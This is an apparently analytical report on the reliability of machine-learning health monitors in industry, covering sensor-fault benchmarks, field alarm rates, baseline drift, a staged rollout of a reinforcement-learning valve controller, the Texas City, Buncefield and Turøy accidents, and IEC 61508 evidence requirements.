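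That result depended on correcting readings cautiously. When they replaced every fuel reading with an estimate, the error was more than six times as large as with no correction. They assumed that 99 per cent of operating hours had no sensor fault, so the small errors added to healthy readings outweighed the benefit of correcting faulty ones. If faults were more frequent, replacing every reading would compare better with no correction. In the turbofan test, the monitor corrected a sensor only after an alarm, so the 63 per cent of faulty readings that raised no alarm kept their full error.

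Training a model on some sensor faults does not always make it more robust to others. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, added eight kinds of sensor fault to the inputs of forecasting models. One dataset came from a wind turbine, where the models predicted power output up to six hours ahead from 65 signals, and another came from road traffic. They trained some models on seven related faults that did not appear in the test. On the traffic data, this made the models less sensitive to the test faults in all three training runs. On the turbine data, it helped in some runs and did harm in others, so a developer could easily report a gain that was due to chance.

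Windmann and colleagues also tested a method that rescales each stretch of input data by its own average and spread, which is meant to help when conditions change. It lowered the error on clean data for two of the four datasets, but under the worst sensor fault it increased the average error on every dataset in every run. Averaging several models reduced errors more consistently, though only slightly on the turbine.

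The results also show that accuracy on clean data is a poor basis for choosing a model. Two of the models predicted the turbine's power slightly better than a third when the sensors worked, but the third had the smallest error when each model was tested under the fault that affected it most. The third model would be the better choice for a monitor that will run for years with ageing sensors.

Domain adaptation goes further than rescaling by training a model on labelled data from one condition and unlabelled data from another, so that the model learns features common to both. Because the training includes data from the new condition, tests of this method show what a plant can gain after it has recorded the new duty, but not how the model will behave on the day the duty changes.

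*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) proposes a way to correct a virtual sensor's estimates during that early period, when engineers may wait hours or days for new laboratory samples and retraining. A language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals to infer why the estimates have become wrong. The software then adds a limited correction, which it reduces or removes when the evidence is unclear. The original model stays unchanged, so engineers can return to the version they validated. Because the correction is limited, it does less damage if the language model mistakes a worn machine for a drifting sensor.

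A single accuracy figure does not show how often a monitor withholds its estimates. At unfamiliar speeds, Dahiya and Gupta's monitor raised false alarms at 17.5 per cent of healthy operating points before any check was applied. The strictest of their checks for familiar speed and torque cut this to 4.1 per cent of the points that passed, but only 63.1 per cent passed. A looser check passed 90.3 per cent and left false alarms at 16.7 per cent. With the strictest check, the engine would be unmonitored at more than a third of its operating points, and the plant would need another way to monitor it there.

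## Field studies and surveys of monitors in service

No plant has a complete list of its true faults, so researchers who test a health monitor on working machines have to compile their own from repair orders, fault codes and complaints. The detection and false-alarm rates they report depend heavily on how they compile that list.

### Seventy-two machines in nine factories

The 72 machines in the fault-prediction study by Poland and colleagues all belong to one company, with factories in Europe, the Middle East and the United States. The records run from January 2024 to December 2025. Each machine has 81 sensor channels for vibration, pressure, temperature, flow and tooling. The model bases its 7-, 14- and 30-day warnings on the past 30 days of readings.

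The team counted a fault as confirmed if at least two of three sources supported it: operator logs, PLC fault codes and maintenance records. Experts decided the unclear cases. The team discarded the data between each fault and the machine's return to normal, and did not count planned maintenance as a fault. The two-source rule filters out stray fault codes, but it drops real faults that only one source recorded. The team did not measure how often two experts would have agreed on a label.

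The model was trained on 43 machines, tuned on 14 and tested on the other 15. Splitting the data by machine avoids the leakage that inflates scores in many bearing tests. But each group included machines from across the nine factories, so the results don't show how well the model would work in a new factory.

| Warning period | Warnings that were correct | Periods with a fault that had a warning |
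|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 76.9% | 75.8% |
| 14 days | 78.3% | 78.7% |
| 30 days | 81.8% | 80.2% |

The model does better over longer periods, probably in part because a longer period is more likely to contain a fault, so a warning is more often right. But a warning that covers a longer period gives the maintenance crew less information about when to act.

The reported accuracy at 30 days is 82.4 per cent, but with a fault in 27 per cent of periods, the 30-day results in the table would give about 90 per cent. Poland and colleagues average each measure over separate evaluation units, which can cause such a gap. The 81.8 per cent is therefore an average across units, and the share of all warnings that were correct could differ.

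The results are also less certain than they look. At 30 days the AUROC is 0.820, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.819 to 0.821. The model makes a new prediction every hour from the previous 720 hours, so successive predictions share 719 hours of data. The interval is narrow because the test contains many nearly identical predictions, and testing on 15 other machines could give a noticeably different result. The team also trained each model only once, so chance may explain part of the lead of the team's model, which is about three percentage points over the best rival.

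Poland and colleagues explicitly assume that the sensors stay calibrated, and no separate software checks for sensor faults. They also assume that conditions stay stable enough for the scaling values from training to fit the test machines. One part of the network responds when its prediction errors keep growing, and they acknowledge that a drifting sensor or a new material can trigger it, just as wear can. In a separate analysis, removing any single non-thermal sensor left the detection rate at about 94 per cent or higher. But a missing sensor is a milder problem than a drifting one, because the software can detect that it is missing.

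### Alarm rates on other machines

*M²AD* (2025) describes a model that combines vibration, temperature and motor current into one anomaly score per machine. Its developers tested it on ten months of records from 130 machines in two Amazon fulfilment centres. They had no list of true faults, so they counted an alarm as correct if a work order for unplanned maintenance followed one to seven days later. By this measure, 19.2 per cent of the existing alarms, which go off when a vibration reading repeatedly exceeds a limit, were correct at one site and 23.1 per cent at the other.

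| | Site A (82 machines) | Site B (48 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by a work order | 35.3% | 26.9% |
| Work orders with a warning | 17.4% | 44.8% |
| Alarms followed by a breakdown | 27.4% | 14.3% |
| Breakdowns with a warning | 17.8% | 52.8% |

The model raised about one alarm per machine every two months, or roughly two a day across both sites. At site A, it gave no timely warning for more than four in five work orders. Adding each machine's throughput and availability to the model's inputs cut false alarms by 16.5 per cent at site A and 12 per cent at site B, but only about half the machines had these data.

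These rates depend on what counts as a correct alarm. When the developers accepted any alarm within a seven-day window, without requiring a day's notice, the share of correct alarms at site A rose from 35 to 60 per cent. Site A also had six times as many breakdown orders as site B, so an alarm there was more likely to be correct by chance. If a machine needs unplanned work every four weeks on average, at irregular intervals, an alarm at a random moment would count as correct about one time in five.

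In *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025) used customers' complaints to identify faults. Their data come from 93 substations run by one utility, each of which transfers heat from a district heating network to a building. Normal-behaviour models detected 60 per cent of the faults before the customer reported a problem, on average 3.9 days ahead.

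The test was easier than daily use. Roelofs and colleagues selected 55 of the 73 recorded faults, those that seemed possible to detect early. They left out faults in the building's own heating system, for instance, because the substation has no sensors there. If the detection rate in their combined score for reliable detection is also 60 per cent, the score of 0.83 implies that about nine in ten detections were real faults. But the test had 55 fault cases and 65 normal ones, while a working substation has only about 1.5 fault reports a year, so a much larger share of alarms would probably be false in service.

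*LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026) reports that about 93 per cent of alerts were genuine, that the models missed almost no faulty samples, and that about 5 per cent of healthy samples caused false alarms. These figures imply that about 40 per cent of the test samples were faulty. At the same error rates, only about one alert in six would be genuine on a pump that is faulty 1 per cent of the time. Many of the false alarms in the study occurred on days when the pump ran under conditions rare in the training data.

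### How the healthy baseline shifts

A machine's normal readings can change in service without any wear. *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring* (Letzgus, 2020) examined 600 signals, mostly temperatures, from 33 wind turbines in their first five years of service. Over about two and a half years, a third of all the signals and more than half of the gearbox signals showed a lasting or temporary change.

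Repairs caused some of the changes. One gearbox bearing ran clearly hotter after a crew replaced a cooling fluid during a scheduled service. In another turbine, a problem with an oil filter lowered the oil pressure until the next service. Sensor problems caused other changes. Several outdoor thermometers drifted severely, and one wind farm had systematic disturbances in the temperature sensors of the motors that turn the blades. Letzgus also lists changes to control set points as a common cause. For example, if new software switches a cooling fan on at 60 °C instead of 50 °C, the machine will run hotter even though its health hasn't changed.

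To find these changes, Letzgus inspected every signal, compared it with the same signal on at least five neighbouring turbines, and checked log files and maintenance records. Few plants could do this routinely. An algorithm from the same study correctly classified more than 90 per cent of the signals as changed or unchanged, but it is designed to clean recorded training data, not to monitor a running machine.

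Seasonal changes are a particular problem for new installations. Only 49 of the 93 heating substations had at least a year of data, and Roelofs and colleagues accepted as little as 14 days for training. A model trained on two weeks in June has no data on how the building behaves when it needs heating. Roelofs and colleagues also removed the first days or weeks of some records, when technicians were still changing the controller's settings, and restarted the training data after any repair that changed normal behaviour.

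### What a shifted baseline costs

In *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, Tveten and Stakkeland (2024) measured how much sudden shifts in motor temperature affect a monitor. They had a combined 162 years of measurements from 45 propulsion motors on 15 ships. Stakkeland works for the electrical-equipment company ABB, and they discovered the shifts during a project to turn a fault detector into a product. On several ships, the motors' temperatures had changed suddenly after maintenance altered the cooling. In one example, the motor settled at about 7 °C cooler than the model predicted.

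Replacing a sensor could have a similar effect. The sensors in one of these motors read different temperatures under the same conditions because they sit in different places, so a replacement in a slightly different position may read higher or lower than the old one.

Tveten and Stakkeland subtracted a running average of earlier residuals from each new one, much like the moving baseline described earlier, rather than retraining the whole model after a shift. The average leaves out the most recent residuals so that the software doesn't subtract the effect of a fault that has just begun. Because real overheating is rare, they added about 1,000 simulated faults to the real data. They also reversed the observed shifts to test what would have happened if the motors had become hotter.

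| Shift and monitor | False alarms | Faults detected | Median warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter, no adjustment | 189 | 93.6% | 49 minutes |
| Hotter, running adjustment | 4 | 89.5% | 42 minutes |
| Hotter, fixed limit of 130 °C | 1 | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Cooler, no adjustment | 4 | 93.1% | 48 minutes |
| Cooler, running adjustment | 4 | 97.0% | 56 minutes |
| Cooler, fixed limit of 130 °C | 0 | 100% | 15 minutes |

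The test data cover roughly 67 motor-years, so 189 false alarms amount to nearly three per motor per year. The adjustment removed almost all of them, but the monitor then missed more faults. After a shift to lower temperatures, the median detection came 9 minutes later without the adjustment than with it. The simulated faults heat the motor by 0.62 °C a minute, so they take about 11 minutes to make up a 7 °C offset, which is close to the observed delay.

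The fixed limit caught every simulated fault but left little time to act. Tveten and Stakkeland suggest keeping it and using the learned monitor for earlier warnings. They note that setting the limit as low as 130 °C required detailed knowledge of how these motors had run in the past. Their adjustment assumes that faults develop within hours while shifts last more than a day, so, like other moving baselines, it can hide slow wear.

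### Reviews of drift monitoring and retraining

There is less evidence about how companies maintain their models in service. Most of it comes from reviews of published work across all industries, which give few figures for machine health monitoring.

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 informal ones, such as blogs and white papers. They found that drift and model performance get far more attention than fairness, privacy and other aspects of responsible use. They also found that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face, and that automated, adaptable monitoring tools are scarce.

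Leest and colleagues, who surveyed 94 studies, report that engineers who monitor models typically set alert rules by personal judgement and often record them only in chat messages or private notes. When such an engineer leaves, the remaining staff may not know why a threshold has its current value.

It is hard to establish how often plants monitor their models for drift. Boadu and colleagues, citing a paper by Mateo-Casalí and colleagues, say that companies rarely do so and that people usually start retraining by hand, but they give no percentage. Tveten and Stakkeland call retraining at fixed intervals "arguably the most common approach in practice", which is a judgement rather than a count. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) also finds it the most common technique, but in research on predicting failures in computer systems. If a plant retrains monthly, a shift in the data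 just after an update can cause false alarms or missed faults for almost a month.

There is similarly little evidence on how operators respond to false alarms. In the interviews and case studies that Leest and colleagues reviewed, practitioners named alert fatigue as a critical problem, because common statistical tests for drift raise too many alerts. *Supervised Transfer Learning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Wind Turbines* (2024) warns that technicians may lose trust in a monitor that mistakes sensor faults for serious damage, and may then dismiss real damage as a sensor fault. These accounts are plausible, but they don't measure how many alarms technicians ignore or how many false alarms it takes before they start ignoring them.

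None of these reviews is a vendor survey, but none surveyed plants either, so they cannot show what share of health-monitoring projects get past a pilot. Letzgus cites one obstacle to getting that far, the manual work of preparing data. Leahy and colleagues (2019) analysed 12 studies of normal-behaviour models on wind turbines, and all but one reported that this work was significant. A team can prepare the data by hand for a pilot on three turbines, but would struggle to do so for a fleet of 300.

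### What published field results leave out

A company that switches off an unreliable monitor has little reason to publish its results, so published results probably come disproportionately from projects that went well. The results for Amazon's old alarms are a partial exception, because the developers of a replacement needed a baseline for comparison.

The fault records are also incomplete. Customers of a heating network notice cold radiators but not wasted heat, so Roelofs and colleagues warn that their labels may miss faults that only reduce efficiency. If a monitor correctly flags such a fault, the alarm counts as false. In the Amazon study, a correct alarm also counts as false if a technician fixes the problem without filing a work order.

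Recordings saved only around shutdowns cannot show how often a detector would raise false alarms in normal operation. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (2026) describes a detector for a particle accelerator whose recorder saves only about 100 turns of the beam around each emergency shutdown, so the data omit the long periods of normal operation in between. The paper proposes running the detector on live data in shadow mode, where it logs its alarms but nobody acts on them. A plant could do the same with a health monitor and count the false alarms per machine per month before anyone relies on it.

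Savings are the hardest result to establish. At the nine factories in the study by Poland and colleagues, production efficiency rose from 78.4 to 90.2 per cent over the two years. But the company also changed its maintenance schedules, operator practices and production processes, and all nine factories used the monitor, so there was no comparison group. Poland and colleagues therefore don't credit the model with the gain. The company could have better separated the monitor's effect from the other changes by introducing it in four randomly chosen factories first and comparing them with the other five.

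### Why supporters accept false alarms

Supporters of early warning argue that a monitor can be useful even if many of its alarms are false. *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) reports a test in which the model detected critical wear in all 17 drills but also raised an alert on 8 of them during their stable phase. The developers chose a cautious threshold and accept these early alerts because an alert leads only to a check, which they describe as free of risk.

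The Amazon results support this argument if inspections are cheap. At site B, about one alarm in seven preceded a breakdown. At the 500 dollars per inspection assumed for the cooling pump, the company would spend about 3,500 dollars for each breakdown it had a chance to prevent. That is far less than the 190,000 dollars a missed fault cost in the same example, but the company saves money only if the inspection finds the fault and technicians keep responding when six visits in seven are fruitless.

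The argument is much weaker if the alarm automatically stops the machine. If the 48 machines at site B raised alarms at the average rate for the two sites, they would stop about 24 times a month, and about 20 of those stops would not prevent a breakdown.

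## Case reports from a chemical plant and from accidents

Since 2022, a learned model has controlled two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The case illustrates how a plant can give a learned model authority in stages, and which safeguards the plant can keep. The model does not estimate machine health, so the case is not evidence of how accurate such estimates are.

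ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, owns the plant, and the Japanese automation company Yokogawa supplied the model. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives the fullest description of the release. It reports a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa sponsored the article and published the other two accounts used here, so the reported results are the companies' own claims.

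### Two valves on a butadiene column

The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Its heat comes partly from steam and partly from waste heat. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady, because swings can spoil the product, and use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. The plant had tried to automate the job with ordinary feedback control and with advanced process control, but neither handled disturbances such as weather changes. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

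ENEOS and Yokogawa began the project in August 2020, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. In Yokogawa's (2023) announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped develop the algorithm, calls the design of this score the key to the method. If the score rewarded only steam savings, for instance, the model could learn to save steam by letting the level fluctuate.

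### From simulator to direct control

Trial and error on the real column would have spoiled product and could have been dangerous, so the model learned on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers then examined its valve movements, safety and likely energy savings. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the savings were unclear, they sent it back for more training.

For the next six months the model only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system. The model now ran on data from real sensors, in real weather. One recommendation every 15 minutes would add up to about 17,500 over six months. The share that operators rejected would be a good measure of how ready the model was, but the companies' accounts don't include it.

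While the model only advises operators, nobody learns what the rejected recommendations would have done. If operators rejected 2 per cent of the recommendations, and each of those would have upset the column, the six months of advice would look faultless and the trouble would begin when the model took direct control. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the rejected recommendations on the simulator.

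In the last stage, the model could adjust the valves directly, within limits set by fixed rules. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which automatically block or stop unsafe operations. Operators could switch the model off and return to conventional control at any time.

### What the companies report

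In the first long trial, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. In Yokogawa's account, a plant staff member recalls that uneasy operators phoned several times at first to ask whether they could stop the model, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The model stayed on, so the operators were presumably told to leave it running. The lack of takeovers therefore depended on the staff's willingness to wait as well as on the model's performance.

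Over the following year, the model kept working despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed. The companies report that it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa's announcement gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so total steam use at the plant may have fallen by a smaller share. Control Global reports that by 2026 the model had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems.

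The plant probably didn't use the same model throughout. Yokogawa's account describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a routine shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. But if Yokogawa built the April version with data from the first trial, it had at most ten weeks to prepare and test it, so that version can't have had its own six months of advice. As a simpler safeguard for later updates, the staff can go back to the current model if a new one doesn't work.

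A plant could release a health monitor in the same order, from simulation and review to advice and then limited control. But the six months would provide much less evidence, because a bad valve setting affects the liquid level fairly soon, whereas it may take months to learn whether an ignored bearing warning was right.

In February 2023 Yokogawa began offering the technology as a service for edge controllers, which are smaller industrial computers installed close to the process.

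The safeguards at Yokkaichi depend on the alarms and interlocks that back up the model. The companies don't say whether these use a different level sensor from the model's. Official investigations of three accidents show how sensors and barriers can fail together. None involved a learned controller, so they can't show whether learned monitors have caused accidents, but a learned monitor would depend on the same kinds of sensors and maintenance.

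### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 52-metre tower that separated hydrocarbons. They overfilled it, and the escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people. The CSB, the American agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the overfilling partly to the tower's level transmitter.

The transmitter measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged body called a displacer, and it covered a span of only 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. Once liquid covers the displacer completely, adding more on top makes no difference to the buoyancy, which then depends only on the liquid's density. The CSB's tests showed that the flooded instrument would read 100 per cent in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. The hot liquid at the base of the tower had a relative density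 of about 0.55, so the instrument read

0.55 / 0.705 = 78 per cent

As the furnace heated the liquid, its density fell, and the reading fell with it while the tower filled.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning, after the first filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
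| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used in a different process with a different liquid. The technicians who calibrated the transmitter did not normally receive the sheet.

The operator had reason to trust the reading, because crews usually started the tower with a high level and he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A check for readings outside the normal range would have found nothing wrong. A model trained on earlier start-ups might also have classified the slow decline as normal.

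The flow readings contradicted the level reading. At 10:10 a.m., about 20,000 barrels a day were flowing into the tower and a meter showed 4,100 flowing out. The outflow reading was itself wrong, because the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even so, the two flow figures implied that the tower was gaining about 105 cubic metres an hour, while the level transmitter showed the level falling. A program that compared the flows with the level could have raised an alarm without knowing which instrument was wrong. The operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it.

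The operator believed the level was safe, so he kept feeding and heating the tower with the outlet closed. He began to open the outlet at 12:42 p.m., but liquid did not start to leave until 12:59. By 1:04 more was leaving than entering, but the heat was still expanding the liquid, and ten minutes later it spilled over the top.

Several barriers should have stopped this earlier. The first high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., but the night crew kept filling the tower past the alarm level, as crews often did. The alarm stayed on until the explosion, so it could not alert the day shift to any further change. A second alarm, with its own switch, did not sound because its parts were worn and misaligned. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years.

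A third alarm, on the drum that caught liquid from the tower's relief valves, made matters worse by failing to sound. When the pressure jumped, the operator took the lack of an alarm to mean that leftover gas was the cause. The alarm's float had a hole in it and was full of fluid. Technicians tested the alarm every six months by pushing the float up with a rod, which showed that the alarm sounded when the float rose, but not that liquid would lift the float. A test of a health monitor has the same weakness if it feeds in a high fault score and checks only whether the alarm goes off.

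The failures also had a common cause in maintenance. Isolation valves should have let technicians cut the instruments off from the process, but they leaked. The leaks had prevented repairs to the transmitter and the second alarm, and probably cleaning of the sight glass. Workers replaced the valves next to the transmitter during the shutdown, but supervisors postponed the transmitter's repair until after the restart. The day before the accident, a supervisor stopped the alarm checks because there was too little time.

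In its preliminary findings, the CSB concluded that BP should not have started the tower with known faults in its level indicator, its level alarm and a control valve. A program could enforce such a rule by blocking a machine from starting, or a model from having any authority, while a work order is open for a sensor that the machine or model needs. This check would not have caught the faults that nobody had recorded.

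### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a missing padlock

Less than nine months later, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (the joint regulator of major industrial hazards in England and Wales), begins its account with a stuck gauge.

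Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 since the evening of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 a.m. the next day, the level on the control-room display stopped rising, although the pipeline was still filling the tank. The tank overflowed by 5:37 a.m. Petrol flowed in at 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when the rate increased. About 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, therefore entered between the time the gauge stuck and 5:37 a.m.

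The gauging system's three high-level alarms all used the stuck reading, so none could go off. The supervisors relied on these alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. They could view only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the screen. They had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline feeding that tank, and investigators found evidence that the supervisors were unsure which pipeline was filling which tank.

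A stuck gauge is harder to detect than a lost connection. The result counter described earlier would keep rising if the software kept sending new copies of the same level. The level was also quite ordinary. It was suspicious because it stayed the same while petrol flowed in.

The supervisors received no warning that the tank level did not match the filling data, and the two official accounts differ on whether the installed gauging system could have given one. The Competent Authority writes that later versions of the system could raise such an alarm. According to an account published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed system could already compare the level with the intended movement of fuel, but staff had apparently not set this up correctly for Tank 912.

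They had earlier signs that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. This restored a normal reading but did not fix the cause, and they did not always log the fault. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. A monitor that restarts automatically after every error could hide a recurring fault in the same way, unless someone counts the restarts.

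The last barrier was a separate high-level switch, which should have closed the incoming pipelines and sounded an alarm. To test it, a technician raised a lever, which set off the alarm, and then returned the lever to horizontal. A padlock was supposed to hold it there, because the switch did not work if the lever dropped any lower. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. The switch could therefore pass its test and stop working as soon as the technician let go of the lever. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

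The switch had its own sensor and way of stopping the flow, so it appeared independent of the gauge. But the contractor that installed the switch also maintained the gauge, and neither the contractor nor the depot's staff understood the padlock. Each fault also made the other more dangerous, because the unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, and the switch was often disabled, which left the gauge as the only protection. A plant that adds a learned monitor to an existing trip should therefore track the faults of both together. If it relies on the trip to make up for the model's errors, it needs proof that the trip still works after each test.

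### Turøy: a crack that released little metal

The third accident is the most closely related to health monitoring. On 29 April 2016, the main rotor came off an Airbus EC 225 helicopter near the Norwegian island of Turøy, killing all 13 people on board. The crew received no warning. Norway's accident investigation board (AIBN) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of the eight second-stage planet gears in the gearbox that drove the rotor (*Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway*, 2018).

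Two systems monitored the gearbox. Magnetic plugs in the oil system caught steel particles, and a cockpit warning appeared if the particles bridged a 2.28 mm gap. The second system, the Health and Usage Monitoring System (HUMS), analysed vibration from the moving parts.

The plugs could give early warning only if a damaged bearing shed particles well before it broke. In this gear, the crack started at a tiny pit in the bearing surface and then grew mostly below it. Before the accident, the damaged surface had shed flakes totalling only 28 square millimetres. The maintenance rules called for removing the gearbox once technicians had found more than 50 square millimetres of particles, or a single particle of about 2 square millimetres.

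The plugs also missed most of the particles that did come off. Tests that Airbus started after an earlier accident showed that they detected only 12 per cent of particles from that part of the gearbox. If that share applied evenly to particles of every size, the gear would have had to release

50 / 0.12 = about 420 square millimetres

before technicians found 50. This is 15 times as much as it actually released. A single large particle could have triggered action sooner, but only if a plug had caught it. The oil cooler also trapped particles that might otherwise have reached the filter, where an inspector could have found them.

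The vibration data showed no rising trend or abnormal behaviour. AIBN concluded that the HUMS design could not detect fatigue fractures in these gears, so the lack of an alert was not evidence that the gears were sound. AIBN recommended research into better detection. A new model or another more sensitive method might find a weaker sign of such a crack, but only if the sensors pick up some effect of the damage.

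At Texas City and Buncefield, people had known for some time that instruments were unreliable. At Turøy, investigators found no malfunction in the particle detectors and no failure to follow the inspection procedures. Technicians checked the plugs six times in the gearbox's last 260 flight hours, most recently about 15 hours before the accident, and found nothing, so the decision to keep flying was correct under the maintenance rules.

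A similar accident happened off Scotland in 2009, when a gear of the same kind broke in a related helicopter. A plug had caught a particle about 36 flight hours earlier, but because of a misunderstanding nobody opened the gearbox. Airbus later removed a ring of magnets from inside the gearbox to help more particles reach the plugs. AIBN found that the actions taken after 2009 were not enough to prevent a second accident, and that the limits of the particle detectors became fully clear only after Turøy. EASA, the European aviation regulator, replied in *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway* that those actions should be judged by what was known at the time.

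Gears removed from other helicopters could have provided more evidence. Fewer than one in ten of these planet gears reached their intended operating time, because inspectors rejected the rest for signs of wear or damage. But Airbus had not cut open any of the gears scrapped at overhaul, so nobody knows whether some had similar hidden cracks.

Once the gear had broken, nothing could keep the rotor attached. AIBN recommended rules under which no failure inside such a gearbox could be catastrophic, because it might be impossible to design a warning system that was efficient enough and gave enough time. A plant can often follow this advice more easily than a helicopter maker. For example, a spare cooling pump that starts when the flow drops keeps the reactor cool even if no model detects that the first pump's bearing is failing.

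## What must be shown before a model may act

The high-level switch at Buncefield could pass its test and still leave the tank unprotected. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers how often such protective equipment may fail and what a company must show before relying on it. Its central standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), requires positive evidence that the equipment will work, so an absence of known faults is not enough.

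### From a hazard to a target

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a machine could injure people or damage the environment and estimate how likely and serious each one is. For the reactor, one hazard is that the cooling pump stops and the reaction runs out of control. If the risk is too high, they add a safety function, an action that brings the machine to a safe state in response to a particular dangerous event. Here it could be a trip that cuts off the reactor's feed and opens an emergency water supply when the reactor reaches a set temperature.

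Suppose cooling fails once in 10 years and the company will tolerate a runaway reaction once in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail in at most one of every 500 cooling failures. If a separate relief valve safely contains 19 out of 20 runaways, the trip may fail in at most one of every 25.

IEC 61508 sorts these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses two scales, one for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year and one for functions that it needs more often or all the time.

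| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip needs SIL 2 on its own and SIL 1 with the relief valve. The SIL 1 figure is valid only if the trip and the valve fail independently, because the calculation multiplies their failure probabilities.

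The numerical targets apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that burns out. Design errors, however, are present in every copy of a product, and the same conditions trigger them every time. IEC 61508 addresses them by prescribing development and checking methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Most of a learned model's mistakes are design errors. For example, a model that misjudges one pump handling thick liquid will misjudge every such pump.

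A model that adjusts the cooling pump's speed would normally belong to the ordinary control system, and the company would rely on the trip for safety. Under IEC 61508, unless the company develops the control system as a safety system, it may not claim a dangerous failure rate for it below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure in 11 years. A bad model also makes the trip necessary more often. If the model's errors raise the rate of cooling failures from one in 10 years to one a year, a runaway can be expected once in 500 years instead of once in 5,000 with the same trip.

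### How little a clean record proves

A long run without failures seems like good evidence, but it proves less than most people expect. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T, or about 3/T

A model that has run for four years without a dangerous failure, about as long as the one at Yokkaichi has been in use, has about 35,000 hours of operation. The bound is therefore 3/35,000, or 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is more than eight times the 10⁻⁵ limit for SIL 1 in continuous operation. The true rate may be far lower, but four years of operation is too little to show that.

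| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (limit for SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ (limit for SIL 2) | 3 million | 342 |
| 10⁻⁷ (limit for SIL 3) | 30 million | about 3,400 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, which increases the required test time from 34 years to 54. A hundred machines could collect 300,000 hours in 125 days, but they would all run the same model through the same season, so a summer test would miss a weakness that appears only in winter.

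For a function that acts only when needed, the company must count faults instead of hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses fewer than one fault in ten, the company must test it on 29 faults, and the model must detect them all. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 takes 299 faults, again with none missed. These must be separate faults on separate machines, and even the Paderborn dataset has only 26 damaged bearings.

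Drift makes the record even weaker evidence, because the formula assumes a constant failure rate. Suppose the rate starts at zero and rises linearly as the sensors age. The final rate is then twice the average, and a clean record limits only the average to 3/T. After four clean years, the present rate could be as high as 6/T, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, and it could double over the next four. Some failures also occur only after a certain amount of drift. If a thermometer's drift first exceeds its safety margin in the eighth month, seven clean months are no evidence that the ninth will be safe.

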